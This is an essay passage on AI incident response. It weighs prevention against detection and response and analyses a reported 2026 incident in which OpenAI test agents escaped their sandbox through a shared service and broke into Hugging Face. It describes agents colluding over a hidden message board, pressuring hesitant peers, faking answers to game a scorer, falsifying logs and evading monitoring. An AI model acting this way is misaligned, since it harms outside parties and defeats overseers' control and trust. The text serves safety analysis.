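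Cyber defenders have coped so far, though with difficulty. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". It strained emergency responders, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. That offers some reassurance about cyberattacks, from which victims can usually recover, but little about a future open model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. The estimates of the delay don't cover biological skills either.

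### Planning from the worst case

*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) long predates this debate and is mainly about the fear of terrorism, but it might serve as a reply to the whole objection. Schneier criticizes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They look at the risks of a decision, ignore its benefits, and expect its supporters to prove that the worst case is impossible. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy, since a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant society might run out of power and collapse. Schneier also objects that these people treat ignorance as a reason to act and fill the gaps in their knowledge with imagination.

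This is a good answer to anyone who would ban a technology merely because they can imagine a disaster. Bostrom sometimes comes close to that. He counts nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody can be sure it would not exterminate humanity, though he also tells readers to use their best estimate of the probability. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the default outcome, not just a possibility, so their critics have to dispute the probability. Schneier also writes that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo, which for superintelligence puts the burden on the people who want to build it.

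Schneier's essay is relevant to the 1 percent chance assumed in the calculation above. If the real chance is 0.01 percent, halving it saves only 0.005 and may not be worth the cost. But response still saves nothing when the loss is unrecoverable. The essay gives a reason to spend less on remote dangers, not to move the money from prevention to response, so it doesn't answer the objection.

### Failures that get past prevention

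Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. His point is that even prevention that is about 99 percent reliable will probably let something through. Suppose safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous episodes, each independent of the others. Over 100 episodes, the chance that at least one gets past them is

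1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

Mengesha also agrees with Bostrom that people can't rely on learning from disasters as they happen. Nuclear and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades, and there may not be that much time with AI, so he proposes rehearsal. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans listing what would make them act and what they would do. They might also have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. One of his scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to make itself more capable. Nobody would know at first how dangerous it was, but there might be time to stop it, and having a plan would make that easier.

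The 63 percent is a strong reason to prepare for failures if they are survivable, but if any one of them could be terminal, it is a reason to have far fewer than 100 dangerous episodes. Mengesha narrows this objection, because many failures on the way to a catastrophe would leave people able to act, but he has no answer for failures that would leave them unable to.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

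Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to narrow the set of terminal failures. He starts from the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. When regaining control is extremely costly but possible, responders first contain the system by cutting off the data centers, networks or power it needs. They must then remove it completely before restoring anything, because hidden copies could start up again.

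Gruetzemacher has no response plan for cases where regaining control is impossible, and he doesn't think one would make sense. He wants experts to list these cases in advance and change the surrounding infrastructure so that regaining control would be extremely costly but possible. Robots, for example, could have hardware that stops them unless a system under human control regularly renews their authorization. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that no hacker can bypass. People would not have to outsmart a superintelligence if these safeguards rested on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around.

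This reply would meet the objection wherever the new safeguards made an irreversible harm at least partly recoverable. If they detected 80 percent of cases and let people recover even 30 percent of the loss in those cases, response would save an average of 24 percent of the loss, where before it saved nothing.

But nobody has shown that the conversion works. Gruetzemacher assumes in his examples that systems that are secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, and he acknowledges that an AI might still persuade people to help it. He leaves detection out of his framework, though he notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. The strongest containment measures, such as shutting down power and production, would probably cut billions of people off from food, water or medical care, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. He therefore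 wants countries to secure their food and medicine supplies first, which would make a shutdown easier to order. All of this has to be in place before an AI escapes, and Gruetzemacher says it is unclear which organizations could manage the work.

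## A test of both views: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

People who would add detection and response to AI safety disagree with those who would rely on prevention on three questions: whether people notice AI failures in time, whether anyone acts on the alarm, and whether safeguards fail separately or one flaw can defeat several of them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies' accounts of the break-in at least partly answer these questions.

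### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran many copies of its models as agents, which work through a task on their own over many steps. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents left this environment through previously unknown flaws in a shared software service. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

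The agents were supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to fake the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers.

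| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test run continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff repair the shared service, which wipes the message board |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
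| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and puts its first containment measures in place |

METR's investigators studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. The evidence on how OpenAI detected and responded to it comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

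### Did OpenAI notice in time?

Under Schwartau's time inequality, P > D + R, protection has to last longer than detection and response take together. If the clock starts just after midnight UTC on July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet, P was about 3 days, because they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on July 11. OpenAI's alert came 11.5 days from the same start and containment followed on July 20, so D + R was about 12 days, which was about 9 days too long.

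OpenAI deserves little credit for the 3 days of protection. Its own barrier had already failed, and the agents spent the time finding login credentials that people had left exposed online and looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI still didn't recognize its own role when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

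OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents, but it was not running it on the ExploitGym tests. The tool uses AI to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitoring the company had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. D would then have been about 2 days, leaving more than a day for the response. On July 19, staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. If they had responded as quickly to the earlier page, they would have prevented the break-in.

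This finding relies on hindsight, because OpenAI tested a system it deployed after the incident and had tuned the monitors in its retrospective analysis to the kinds of behavior it had just discovered. The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

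Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring." OpenAI explained that it had monitored only its "highest risk workloads," but a test of hacking skills with safeguards turned off seems to be one of them.

### Did anyone act on the alarms?

There were warnings before the July 19 alert. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May had noticed the central problem more than six weeks before the breach. Another alert came on June 27, two weeks before the breach. That day, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

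Schneier's account of detection in *Secrets and Lies* helps explain what went wrong. The responders noticed the activity, located it and identified the agents behind it, but they misjudged what the agents could do. The same actions by an intruder would probably have worried them more. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

The repair on July 5 shows how a system can be restored before anyone understands what went wrong. The agents had used the shared service so heavily that it broke down. Staff took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and brought a rebuilt version online. Tests resumed on July 7. The rebuild erased the message board. On-call staff had come across the board a week earlier, but the leaders of the response did not yet know that it existed or why it mattered. About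 a day after the tests resumed, agents found another way onto the internet. This was a version of Schneier's conflict between recovery and forensics, except that OpenAI had preserved the evidence and resumed testing before anyone had understood it.

OpenAI's detection was patchy, but its response was worse. Counting from the June 27 alert, when detection was complete, P was 14 days, but staff took 22 days to start shutting the tests down for good. Earlier detection would not have helped unless somebody had also judged the danger correctly.

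### Did the safeguards fail separately?

OpenAI had separated the agents from the internet and from one another. Both safeguards depended on the shared service, and the agents used it to get around both, which made this a common-cause failure.

OpenAI also ran the test without other safeguards. It had deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and it did not apply the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its models in commercial products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. It also found that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These preliminary results suggest that the missing safeguards would have added protection.

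The agents' own restraint was not an independent safeguard either. Some agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical." But others changed their minds under their peers' influence. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Hundreds of copies of a model can't serve as hundreds of separate checks if a message that persuades one is likely to persuade the rest.

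Two safeguards did work independently of the others. The first was OpenAI's general security tool, which raised the alerts of June 27 and July 19 without relying on the sandbox or on the agents' reasoning. On July 19, however, the agents obtained some of the tool's credentials, which put its independence at risk. The second was Hugging Face's own security, which had no connection to the test. It found the intrusion before OpenAI did, which supports the argument for safeguards outside the developer's control.

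### At Hugging Face, prevention got in the way of response

Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the break-in. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it then had AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

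The responders first tried leading commercial models for this work, which required submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safety guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house.

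A preventive measure therefore slowed the response to an attack by models running with fewer guardrails. Hugging Face says this is "not an argument against safety measures," and advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. AI companies could also approve trusted defenders for access in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access, but only after the attack. The episode also complicates the case against open-weight models, since the lack of developer control that makes them dangerous also made one useful here.

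Hugging Face was faster than OpenAI, but it still lost data. The last attacker action it could reconstruct was on July 13, more than two days after the agents first got in, according to its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit, because METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 and doesn't know why.

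### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, a grouping close to Schneier's triad. It removed the shared service from the research environment. High-risk agents now run inside two separately controlled layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of computers, so that breaking one should not open the other.

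OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets time limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After such an alert, staff must now show that a run is safe to continue, whereas on June 27 a run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also adding rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which its May 2026 response plan had left open.

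OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers. If half of a company's model use were monitored, as measured by computing, its total bill for running models would rise by 10 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, though a spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

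The delays may have cost more. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down because its own safeguards were good enough. A company that pays for monitoring and pauses training may fall behind rivals that do neither, so it is uncertain how long such measures will last without outside pressure.

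### People and machines in the response

The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when another internal research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took 11.5 days. The response was still slow, and if the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

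Later that month, TechSpot reported, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and tested them further. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out its revised safeguards, including a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene, and that OpenAI designed the system to stop the models if the system itself goes down. That design should prevent a repeat of September, when the shutdown failed and the model kept running.

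The 35 seconds cover only the halt, which is the last step. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the staff use all of their 30 minutes to decide, the full delay is just over an hour, and the halt makes up about 1 percent of it. Any large further gain therefore has to come from faster detection or decisions. OpenAI has automated one of those decisions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

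Schneier wrote in 2014 that incident response can't be automated. These incidents support his view that response needs human judgment, but they also show that people can respond too slowly. On July 19, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from OpenAI's cloud storage and created an administrator account. An automatic stop could have prevented this, but only if the system had identified what to stop, and even staff didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later. In September the automation failed and a person had to step in.

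For test runs, it makes sense to let machines stop the work and have people decide whether to restart it, because a mistaken stop wastes some research time, while wrongly continuing can let agents break into another company. A mistaken stop does more harm when customers depend on the system, as with the shop's server in Schneier's example.

### Why the dispute over irreversible harm remains open

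Hugging Face could repair most of the damage. It replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It could not undo the copying of private data, but the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the hacking tests. The incident was therefore not the kind of unrecoverable loss that the case for relying on prevention is about.

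The agents were also easier to catch than a hostile AI might be. They wrote out their plans in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. An AI trying to deceive people might leave fewer signs, so the 15-minute detection in September may not carry over to it. OpenAI has acknowledged that reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch all misbehavior and can lead a model to hide its intent.

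Both sides can therefore find support in the incident. Someone who favors prevention can point out that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If they had been doing something irreversible, OpenAI would have responded a week too late. OpenAI has since put more weight on prevention. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone who favors the triad can answer that prevention failed because of flaws nobody knew about, that another company detected the intrusion, and that OpenAI learned enough from a survivable failure to detect the next one far sooner.

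Schneier responded to the incident by asking why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also "an experiment that escaped the lab." The threat of prosecution might make developers more careful, but a trial, like a better monitoring system, comes after the damage. Incidents of this kind can show how quickly people notice and stop an escaped AI, but because people can study only the incidents they survive, they can't learn from them whether some other failure would be over before anyone could stop it.
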